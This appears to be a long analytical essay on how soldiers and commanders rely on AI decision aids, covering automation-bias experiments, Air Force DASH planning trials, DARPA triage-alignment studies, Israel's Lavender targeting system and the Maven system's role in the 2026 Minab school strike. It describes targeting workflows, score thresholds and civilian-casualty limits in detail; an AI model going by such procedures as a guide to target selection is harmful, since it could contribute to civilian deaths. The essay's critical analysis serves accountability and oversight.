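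Whether this counts as "overtrust" depends on what participants could have known. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate robot in about four of twelve trials. In the experiment, such a participant disagreed with the robot in six. Few people would notice the difference, and without feedback participants had no other evidence that the robot was useless. The result shows how people treat advice of unknown quality when they are unsure of themselves, but not whether they would keep following a tool they had seen fail.

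Soldiers can easily end up in the same position, because perhaps nobody will visit the site of a strike to find out who was there. But Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real target identification, and they ask for studies with military, police and medical staff.

Faulty AI advice may continue to affect people's decisions after the AI is switched off. In the last of three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had sorted images with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they worked alone. They also extended the bias to images that were evenly balanced between the two categories. An armed force that treats soldiers as a backup for faulty software should therefore consider how long they have been using it.

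### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three rounds of the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas. In each round, software developers worked with serving operators on tools for battle management, which means directing forces during a fight. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first round, in April, as a two-week event in which developers had to produce working software.

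In the July round, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, according to the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). That is about 300 solutions per problem from each company, far more than anyone could read in the time. The department said the software was about as accurate as people. It also described a case in which changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was less positive about the round. A hallucination is an output that looks normal but is false or irrelevant.

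The September round, DASH-3, produced the figures that attracted the most attention. Deb Henley, a public affairs writer at the wing that hosted it, wrote the Air Force's account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Henley reports that six industry teams and one Air Force team tested tools with American, Canadian and British operators. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base republished the article with a photograph taken at the event on 24 September.

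The task was to draw up courses of action, which are sequences of steps to carry out a commander's intent. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave the example of a bomber that can approach its target by several routes. Each route has its own risks and needs its own refuelling, intelligence and protection from air defences. He said the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met both criteria.

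Henley does not say who judged whether the plans were viable, whether the judges knew which plans came from software, how many they scored or what made a plan fail. If the judges checked fuel, timing and distance, software that calculates all three would naturally do well, and people might lose points for arithmetic while still having the better tactical idea. The result would be much more impressive if experienced officers judged every plan without knowing its source. It is also unclear whether the human score of 48% reflects a hard problem, a strict standard or a shortage of time.

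The comparison also pits the best software tool against typical human performance. Picking the best of several scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. Suppose that all seven tools had a true rate of 85% for producing viable plans and that judges scored 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the top tool would score about 93% on average. The human figure would not be inflated in this way if it averaged everyone's plans. A fairer comparison would use the average for all seven tools, or compare the best tool with the best human planners.

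Ohlund said the software was up to 90% faster than traditional methods, but going from 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95%. The two figures may come from different measurements. Neither includes the time a person needs to read a machine's plan and decide whether to trust it. An operator could spend ten minutes checking a plan and still finish well ahead of traditional methods, but it is unclear whether she would take that time in combat.

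Although this was a test of teaming, the published results compare software with people and provide little information about teams. They omit the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate, which are both required to use the formula for team failures. If a commander receives ten plans from the best tool, and each independently has a 3% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is about 26%. The outcome then depends on whether someone spots it.

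The participants' comments touch on reliance. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived sceptical but came to trust the system more, and found that some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation. Her description is consistent with the 97% figure if a viable plan can still need work. It also shows an operator editing plans, which is probably the most useful form of teaming here, but the Air Force gives no score for it. Her growing trust was justified if the tools were as good as reported, but an operator who had seen worse plans that were equally convincing might have said much the same.

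Ohlund also said his team had observed no hallucinations in DASH-3. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors. Organisers monitored the outputs throughout, but monitors, like operators, can miss subtle errors. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

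The September task differed from the July one, and neither account shows that the two rounds used the same standard of validity. The move from parity with people in July to a two-to-one lead in September therefore does not establish progress over those two months.

### Medics and decision-makers who share their priorities

In the Moment, a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), concerns decisions on which experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. Its main example is battlefield triage, deciding which casualties to treat first. Turek (2024), of DARPA, defines trust for the programme's purposes as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. He hopes that a numerical score of how closely the algorithm's priorities match those of a trusted human can help establish appropriate trust.

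To build such an algorithm, researchers have to make priorities measurable. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios in which each choice is labeled with how strongly it expresses an attribute such as risk aversion. Researchers give a language model a target level of the attribute, and the model has to pick the choice that fits it. An algorithm is "aligned" with a medic if it tends to choose as she would.

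In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in a trial with military medics at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. ParaData, an online archive of Britain's airborne forces, lists 16 Medical Regiment as a participant. The British government published the fullest official description, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, in March 2026.

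The researchers first measured each medic's priorities, using scenarios on a desktop computer and then simulated mass-casualty incidents in virtual reality. Some questions concerned merit, such as whether to treat an attacker or a victim first. Others concerned how long a casualty might live, what their quality of life might be, and whether the medic favoured people from a similar military background when injuries were comparable. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or conflicted with them. Participants, who did not learn until afterwards that this medic was an AI, reviewed its decisions and judged whether they trusted it enough to delegate to it.

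Dstl does not appear to have published any results. The official description does not give an outcome or the number of medics, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that analysis was still under way.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, presents some American results from the same programme, with data from 64 military medical staff. The researchers had recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. They measured each participant's priorities, then showed them decisions by an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and an unadjusted baseline AI, and asked how much they trusted each one.

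Participants trusted an AI more when its choices resembled their own. The correlation was modest, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation looks much stronger, since participants who had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline picked the aligned one 85% of the time.

These findings are compatible, because even a small preference can settle nearly every choice between two options. The 85% figure measures which machine people would choose. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would delegate to a machine at all, because a forced choice can't show whether a medic would rather have kept the decision. The British design comes closer to measuring this, because medics judged whether they trusted the decision-maker enough to delegate.

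The British researchers did not mention the AI to the medics, so that the medics would not react to the word "AI" and the trial would isolate the effect of shared priorities. The trial can therefore only show whether medics would delegate to what they took for a colleague. Their willingness to delegate to software may differ, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people responded differently to identical advice depending on whether they thought it came from an analyst or an algorithm. A further group of medics who knew about the AI from the start would have let the researchers measure the difference.

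Neither trial can show whether delegation was wise, because the researchers deliberately chose questions without right answers. A medic who favours soldiers from her own unit may delegate to a system that does the same, and this would count as successful alignment in the trial. Real triage also involves matters of fact, such as whether a quiet casualty is bleeding internally, and a system that shares the medic's values could still get these wrong. Such errors would matter less if she stayed to check the system's decisions, but Kitware, which builds AI for the programme, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the phase that began in April 2025 aims at delegation with the human off the loop.

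### Cadets advised by a robot

Most experiments last under an hour, but people may treat a machine differently after working with it for months. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who spent three months in a simulated command centre as part of a course. A robot with a human-like face helped 41 of them with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets, and a person did the same job for the other 21.

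At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which soldiers or civilians had to die. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with 4 million. The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and a third time after it recommended that they minimise civilian deaths.

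After the initial advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. When the advice reversed, 28 of these 30 changed again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original answer, and nearly all the others became more protective of civilians.

The robot seems to have been about as influential as a person, though the groups were small. By a rough calculation, these numbers are compatible with a true gap of 25 percentage points in either direction. Several cadets denied that a machine could give moral advice, and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". Yet cadets advised by a robot changed their choices as often as those advised by a human. A soldier's stated opinion of a system may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences her.

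All the cadets received the recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice. Some may have changed their minds only because they were asked again, or because the new recommendation made them notice a consideration they had overlooked. Tossell and colleagues found that few cadets said they were simply following the assistant, which is consistent with the advice having led them to weigh the lives differently. Because the dilemma has no agreed solution, the experiment cannot show whether the half who changed their answers were too compliant or the others too stubborn.

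### Do explanations improve decisions?

Showing people the reasons for a recommendation helps them judge it only if it makes them more likely to accept good advice than bad. If the reasons make all advice more persuasive, they raise trust without helping people tell the difference. By the formula for team failures, this could still reduce total failures when the tool is very accurate, but people would accept more of its wrong outputs.

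Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested explanations in a pilot study for In the Moment. They recruited 263 civilians with no triage experience, most of them through Reddit. Participants made choices in four written triage scenarios, then reviewed an artificial decision-maker's choices in similar cases, which either matched or opposed their own. One group could press a button to read the decision-maker's reasons, one saw them automatically and one received none. All participants then rated how much they trusted it.

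Agreement had the clearest effect on trust. When the decision-maker chose as the participant had, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time if agreement had no effect. For participants given no explanations, the odds were 0.64 times those of participants who could open explanations with a button. A drop that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. Showing the explanations automatically instead of behind a button made practically no difference.

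Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI, but their estimates show a larger effect on those who disagreed. Removing explanations multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 among participants who disagreed with the AI and by about 0.90 among those who agreed. The difference between these figures could easily be due to chance, so the study supports neither conclusion.

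A larger sample might settle whether explanations raise trust in this setting, but not whether they improve decisions, because participants gave only ratings and the scenarios had no right answers. Anyone who buys a military system because it provides explanations should therefore ask for evidence that the explanations helped users catch more of its errors, not only that users found them reassuring.

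Other changes to the screen or the procedure may be more promising. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think harder reduced their over-reliance on the AI. They suggest requiring people to think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Either would be easy to test with soldiers. But both take time, and speed is a large part of what the Air Force hopes to gain from its planning software.

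### Speed, delegation and correct reliance

The experiments measured different outcomes, and success on one tells an armed force little about the others.

| Study | Participants | Main measurement | Needed to measure soldiers' correct reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 civilians | Switching after right and wrong advice | Trained personnel |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Changes of answer after random advice | Trained personnel and a realistic tool |
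| DASH-3 | American, Canadian and British operators | Speed and viability of plans | Counts of bad plans approved and good plans rejected |
| British In the Moment trial | Military medics | Willingness to delegate | Cases with a right answer |
| McVay and colleagues | 64 military medical staff | Trust and choice between AIs | Cases with a right answer |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 military cadets | Changes in moral judgement | A task with a right answer |
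| Smith and colleagues | 263 civilians | Trust ratings | Trained personnel, right answers and final decisions |

DASH would need the smallest change because it already has serving operators, realistic software and judges who decide whether a plan is viable. The organisers could record each operator's verdict on every plan before the judges announced theirs, then count the bad plans the operator approved and the good ones the operator rejected. They could also compare the team's plans with those of a group working without software and with the software's unedited plans, to see whether the team did better than people or software alone.

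This would be slow when errors are rare. If 3% of plans are bad, operators would have to review more than 3,300 to encounter 100 bad ones. The organisers could add more bad plans, but operators will probably look harder if one plan in five is bad than if one in 33 is. The trial would then overstate the share of bad plans they would catch in normal use.

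## Lavender in Gaza: review time, error rates and command policy

An operator in a trial like DASH can reject any plan she thinks is bad. Israeli intelligence officers who used a targeting tool called Lavender in Gaza have described a much narrower role, in which the only check the army required on a suspected junior militant was whether the person the software had marked was a man.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published jointly with the Israeli outlet Local Call, relies on six unnamed officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and had used AI to generate targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny central parts of their account. +972 had shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the newspaper's report on Lavender is not independent confirmation.

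### From score to strike

Lavender reportedly gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on data about known members, and it then searched for other people with similar characteristics. A 2021 book gives examples of what could raise a person's score in such a system, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. +972 Magazine identified the book's author as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit.

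Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred from a 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI that Lavender probably uses positive unlabeled learning. In this method, developers give the algorithm some known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. Anyone in the larger group could be a civilian or an unidentified militant, so the training data alone can't show how often the software is wrong. Measuring that requires someone to investigate a sample of the people it marks. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, describes a simpler tool, in which people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds everyone who has them.

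The officers described several steps between a score and a strike, with people making decisions at each of them.

| Step | What software reportedly did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Compared residents with known militants | Whom to count as a militant in the training data |
| Listing | Ranked residents by score | The score above which someone became a potential target |
| Checking | Supplied the name | Whether the person was male, often from a voice |
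| Locating | Tracked the person and sent an alert when he reached home | Which names to track |
| Planning | Estimated how many civilians were in the house | Which bomb to use and how many civilian deaths to accept |

The tracking software was called Where's Daddy?. Another tool, the Gospel, marked buildings instead of people.

In earlier wars, an officer had to gather evidence that a person was a senior commander, find his home and establish when he was there. After 7 October, the officers said, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so it needed a quick way to find them.

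About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human". The 20 seconds was his own practice, and the investigation doesn't describe it as a limit set by the army.

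### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each one.

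Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, since a directive can require a careful examination that officers under pressure skip. Elliott reconciles most of the dispute this way, as he thinks the IDF is describing what the tools were designed to do and the officers are describing what happened in the war. But the IDF's reply contradicts the officers' claim that the army itself had approved the shorter check.

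The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation. In it, the head of AI described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, while humans set the threshold for an attack. He may have been describing a system other than Lavender, but Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology.

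Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, Israeli academics whom Elliott cites, say that such tools are only a preliminary step, and that senior intelligence officers and lawyers then review the recommendations and sometimes reject them. If so, these reviewers could still have caught a wrong name that got past B., depending on what they looked at. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that, with so many strikes to approve, legal advice may have amounted to confirming that the predicted deaths were within an accepted number. That check would not reveal that the target was the wrong man.

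Outside researchers have been unable to settle these disputes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, but could not document when and where it used any of the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI says nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. In *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, Andersin (2025) also found the reporting limited and difficult to verify.

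The officers also contradict each other. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war. Another said that tens of thousands of Lavender's names went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. If the first officer is right, the bombing had largely ended by the time the army reportedly approved the lists, and Lavender influenced far fewer strikes than the investigation implies.

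### What 206 hours and 3,700 names measure

B. said that Lavender, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as potential targets. Checking each name for 20 seconds would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in three eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per name, the same ten officers would need about 77 shifts each, or almost 6,200 hours in total.

This calculation shows what a 20-second check makes possible, but not how long anyone spent on the list. B. said he checked dozens of names a day, and even sixty would have taken him 20 minutes, so the number of names assigned to him doesn't explain why he was so quick. Either other duties filled his day, or the army didn't require a longer check.

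An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 wrong names out of 37,000. The 3,700 figure is less certain, partly because the size of the list kept changing. Andersin writes that Lavender produced "at least 37,000" recommendations in the first six weeks, but B. said the list's peak size depended on where the army set the threshold.

The error rate also comes from a single sample. If the staff checked 300 names, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 13% from sampling error alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. The staff reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is a looser standard than membership of its armed wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a civil defence worker could count as affiliated and still be a civilian. One officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said they had included such workers in the training data.

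Neither 37,000 nor 3,700 is a count of strikes or deaths. The army might not have found a person on the list, or might have decided not to bomb his building. Someone else might have been carrying his phone, and a strike on one person could kill his whole family. According to Palestinian Health Ministry figures cited by +972, Israel killed about 15,000 Palestinians in the first six weeks of the war, fewer than half the number of names on the list at its peak. A later +972 Magazine investigation, *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, reported that classified Israeli intelligence put the number of militants killed at about 8,900. These totals don't show how many of the dead Lavender had marked.

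### Choices outside the software

B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because his superiors were shouting for more. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so a larger share of them are likely to be misidentified. Suppose, with invented figures, that a high threshold yields 20,000 names, of which 10%, or 2,000, are wrong. Lowering it adds 17,000 names, of which 30%, or 5,100, are wrong. The full list now has 7,100 wrong names, or 19%, even though the model is unchanged. The army's 90% result would no longer apply to the list that officers were using.

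Junior staff could also expand the list of people to track. One officer said he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought someone more senior should have made such a serious decision.

The number of civilian deaths that commanders would accept probably mattered more than the software's accuracy. Two officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult because whole families were often at home, and that the army then raised it again. The NZ Herald reported a similar figure of about 15, which the Israeli human rights organisation Breaking the Silence had taken from soldiers' testimonies. Some of these soldiers may also have spoken to +972, so the two reports may not be independent. The Herald also quoted Mimran,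 a former legal adviser to the IDF, as saying that the limit in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. The IDF denies that it decides by category how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

A rough calculation compares the effects of the limit on bystander deaths and of misidentified targets. In 100 hypothetical strikes on supposed junior militants, ten of the targets are really civilians, and the limit allows up to 20 bystander deaths per strike.

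| | Most civilian deaths allowed |
|---|---|
| 10% wrong names, limit of 20 | 2,010 |
| No wrong names, so 90 strikes, limit of 20 | 1,800 |
| 10% wrong names, limit of 5 | 510 |

Eliminating every identification error in Lavender would lower the maximum number of permitted deaths by about 10%, while the stricter limit would lower it by about 75%. Both percentages are reductions in the maximum, and actual deaths would depend on who was in each house.

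The required check also limited how many wrong names an officer could catch. Checking whether the target was male could reveal an error only if the marked person was a woman. If women made up a tenth of the wrong names, an officer could catch at most 10% of the errors this way, however alert and sceptical the officer was.

The demand for speed seems to have come before the wide use of Lavender. Elliott calculated from the air force's announcements that Israel struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours of its air campaign. He guessed that ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would leave each about 17 minutes per target, and considered diligent review at this rate implausible. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply to Elliott that a lawyer does not have to review every target, and that Elliott put too much faith in unnamed sources.

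The army did not need Lavender's lists to strike at great speed, since those 100 hours ended more than a week before it reportedly approved the lists, though the Gospel may have supplied targets from the start. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites IDF figures of 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. That is about 18 an hour, half the initial rate, though the two counts may define a target differently.

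### What a technical audit would have missed

A good audit of the model could have found the civil defence workers in the training data and measured the error rate at several thresholds. It would not have shown that officers lowered the threshold on slow days, that they checked only the target's sex, or that commanders allowed each strike to kill up to 20 bystanders.

Army staff checked the accuracy of several hundred of Lavender's names while it was still an auxiliary tool. According to the officers, the army stopped requiring a fuller review because of the favourable result of this small technical audit, and so removed most of the human checking. This strongly supports the thesis that armed forces should assess people and software together, because a test of the software alone changed what the people did.

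The IDF also seems not to have measured Lavender's accuracy in use. RUSI notes +972's claim that the IDF abolished damage assessments for strikes on junior militants. Without them, analysts had little chance of learning that they had bombed the wrong person, and developers had no new errors to use in correcting the model. RUSI found no indication that the IDF was trying to learn from its strikes.

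### Was the cause policy or interaction?

Noah Sylvia argues in the RUSI commentary that failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices". The reported facts strongly support this view. Automation bias poorly describes what the officers reported, because they said the army knew the error rate and accepted it for junior targets. One defended the decision, saying that in war there is no time to investigate every target and that he was willing to live with the mistakes. An officer who follows such a policy may have perfectly calibrated trust, since he can know that one name in ten is wrong and still approve them all.

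Calling this a failure of human-AI interaction could help the commanders who set the limits avoid scrutiny, because an inquiry might then blame Lavender or the psychology of the officers who used it. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) uses the economist Dan Davies's term "accountability sinks" for arrangements that shift responsibility for an outcome from people to technologies or processes.

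Nadibaidze, Bode and colleagues put more weight on interaction and apply Bode's idea of distributed agency to systems like Lavender. On this view, the policy can't be separated from the tool that made it practical. Suppose an analyst needed ten hours to investigate one person by the old method. Investigating all 37,000 people listed would take 370,000 hours, or about two months of twelve-hour days for 500 analysts. An army without the software would have needed a shorter list or much more time.

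The software may also have made officers more willing to kill. B. said that everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," he told +972. "And that made it easier." His account is partly a defence of Lavender, because angry people working by hand might have chosen worse targets. Testing that defence would require the error rate of officers who picked similar targets without the software, and nobody appears to have published that figure.

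Those who blame the policy can reply that an army determined to bomb junior militants at home would have found another way to choose them, and the pace of the first 100 hours makes this plausible. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Yuval Abraham, who wrote the +972 investigation, attributed the deaths of entire families to the combination of the targeting systems and an "extremely permissive" bombing policy.

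If the officers' account is accurate, policy explains most of the scale of the harm, and the software helps explain how the army could apply that policy to so many people. This counts against the narrow version of the thesis, that the main problem is soldiers trusting machines too readily. The experiments on deference tested people who were free to disagree with the advice, but these officers were reportedly following a protocol. Andersin recommends that commanders learn more about the technology and take enough time to verify its targets. Both would help a commander who wanted to find errors, but neither would have helped B. much unless his orders had also changed.

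A broader version of the thesis holds up better, since it treats procedures and command as parts of the system to be assessed. Such an assessment would examine the threshold, the check for sex and the civilian limits. But it can only inform the people who receive it, and the commanders in this account already knew that about a tenth of the names were wrong. A more thorough report would have restrained them only if someone outside the chain of command had the power to act on it.

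## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. US planners were using the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir, and officials have given different accounts of how much it had to do with the mistake. Congress is outside the American chain of command and could act on a critical report about the strike, but in mid-October 2026 it was still waiting for one.

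### From raw data to ranked targets

Maven gathers satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence in one place and presents it to planners and commanders. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it in a video that Palantir posted in March. According to KTVZ, the video shows the software identifying potential targets and moving them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Stanley said staff used to do this in eight or nine systems, moving detections by hand. The Washington Post reported that Maven also generated and prioritised targets in Iran, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

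Accounts differ on what Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, contributed to this. War on the Rocks describes Maven as "running" Claude while it helped to generate and prioritise targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up target lists.

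These accounts may all be true. An officer who builds a list from points of interest chooses the targets himself, but he is unlikely to consider a place the software did not flag, or to look at every place with equal suspicion. Bode meant this kind of influence when she wrote of distributed agency.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in a video statement reproduced by Newswav that AI tools sift data in seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". People also maintained the databases that Maven drew on and set the pace of the campaign.

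Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software may well have improved since. Such a test measures whether a program can tell a truck from a tank, which it could do perfectly without any information about who uses a building.

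### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and many other reports. On 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000 targets. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists among them more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

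That makes about 42 targets an hour on the first day and about 14 an hour over the whole period. The first-day rate is slightly higher than the 36 an hour Elliott calculated for Israel's opening days in Gaza. War on the Rocks divides the first day by a thousand strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision.

The 86 seconds are the average gap between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a review. If fifty teams had worked in parallel, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners can also prepare fixed targets long before a war. Calculating the real review time would require knowing how many reviewers there were and when they started, and neither is public. Officials gave Bloomberg better evidence of haste, saying that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time available to finalise targets.

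### How the school remained a target

The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which Just Security describes as a lawful military target. The school's plot was once part of the military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that by 2017 commercial satellite images showed the school walled off from the compound, with separate entrances, and that images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings.

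In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database planners used to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update the database. In February 2026 the database still listed the school as an IRGC facility, which was about nine years out of date.

The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the older target database, MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS. The Decoder reports that when Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson answered only in general terms, saying that the assigned analysts work thoroughly.

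Unnamed officials have disclosed the official findings to the press. On 11 March The New York Times reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that the United States was at fault, possibly because of outdated target data. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake in war. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed the American role to the Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

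Months later, officials familiar with the fuller investigation told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also mentioned cuts to the staff responsible for protecting civilians. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. None of the reports offers evidence that Maven malfunctioned or picked the school without human involvement. Most of the articles that repeat the officials' account rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so they do little to corroborate it.

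If that account is right, this was discord that nobody noticed. Staff believed Maven was checking the age and consistency of its data, which Palantir says was not its function. Their over-reliance was unusual because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, rather than accepting a false warning or label that Maven had generated.

An ordinary accuracy test that used the main database as its answer key would have missed this, because the testers would have marked "military facility" as correct. To find the problem, they would have had to plant outdated records among current ones, give them all to a planning team using Maven, and count how many of the planted records the team questioned.

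Still, the error could have happened without AI. A planner using a printout of the same database would also have read that the school was a military site. The analysts who reviewed the database in peacetime had far longer than 86 seconds and did not correct it. This supports the officials who spoke of ordinary human error. But a planner without Maven might have felt obliged to check a recent image of the site, which would have shown a football pitch.

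### Separating human error from machine error

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as human error. Someone who relies too much on software has made a human error, so the March account and the later one can both be correct. Leaving two databases unconnected was also a human choice, though it meant that a machine received bad data. The companies and officials who have commented all have a reason to place the fault elsewhere.

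The larger difficulty is that an approval looks the same in the log whether the officer studied the target for an hour or just clicked on a name. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. When the crew of the Vincennes were interviewed, several sincerely remembered a descent that never happened, and Fogarty could correct them only because he had the ship's tapes.

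Maven's equivalent of those tapes would have to record more than they did, because an investigator can't rely on rerunning a prompt to find out what a language model originally produced. The model can give different outputs for the same prompt, and its maker can replace it with a new version.

| Question about the strike | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who or what nominated the school? | A log of each nomination and change in rank, marked as a person's or the software's |
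| What did Maven hold on the site? | A copy of the target record and images as they stood on 28 February, with their dates |
| Did Claude handle this target? | The saved requests and replies, with the version of the model |
| What did reviewers look at? | A record of which images and files they opened, and for how long |
| Did anyone object? | Rejections, comments and messages, including withdrawn ones |
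| What did staff think Maven checked? | Training material, written procedures and the contract's requirements |

Even a complete set would not show whether the same staff would have caught the error without Maven. To test this, the Pentagon could give the old record, mixed in with others, to fresh teams, varying whether they have the software and how much time they get.

War on the Rocks also argues that a targeting process improves when reviewers can reconstruct how a mistake was made. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. If software nominates targets in a way nobody can trace, reviewers will not be able to do the same for its mistakes. The problem at Minab was more ordinary, because the wrong entry was in a database where anyone with access could read it.

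### The September hearing and the unreleased report

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) sums up their concern as targeting that moves faster than people can check it. The Minab case supports their point about approval, because by every published account people had the final say over targets and still did not catch the error. It supports their point about speed less clearly, because the crucial failure was already seven years old.

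By mid-October the dispute had shifted to access to the Minab report. Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they meant to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, The Straits Times reported. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said it was continuing. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, so the deadline would not start until the report was declared complete. The Senate's draft also contains a measure to force its release.

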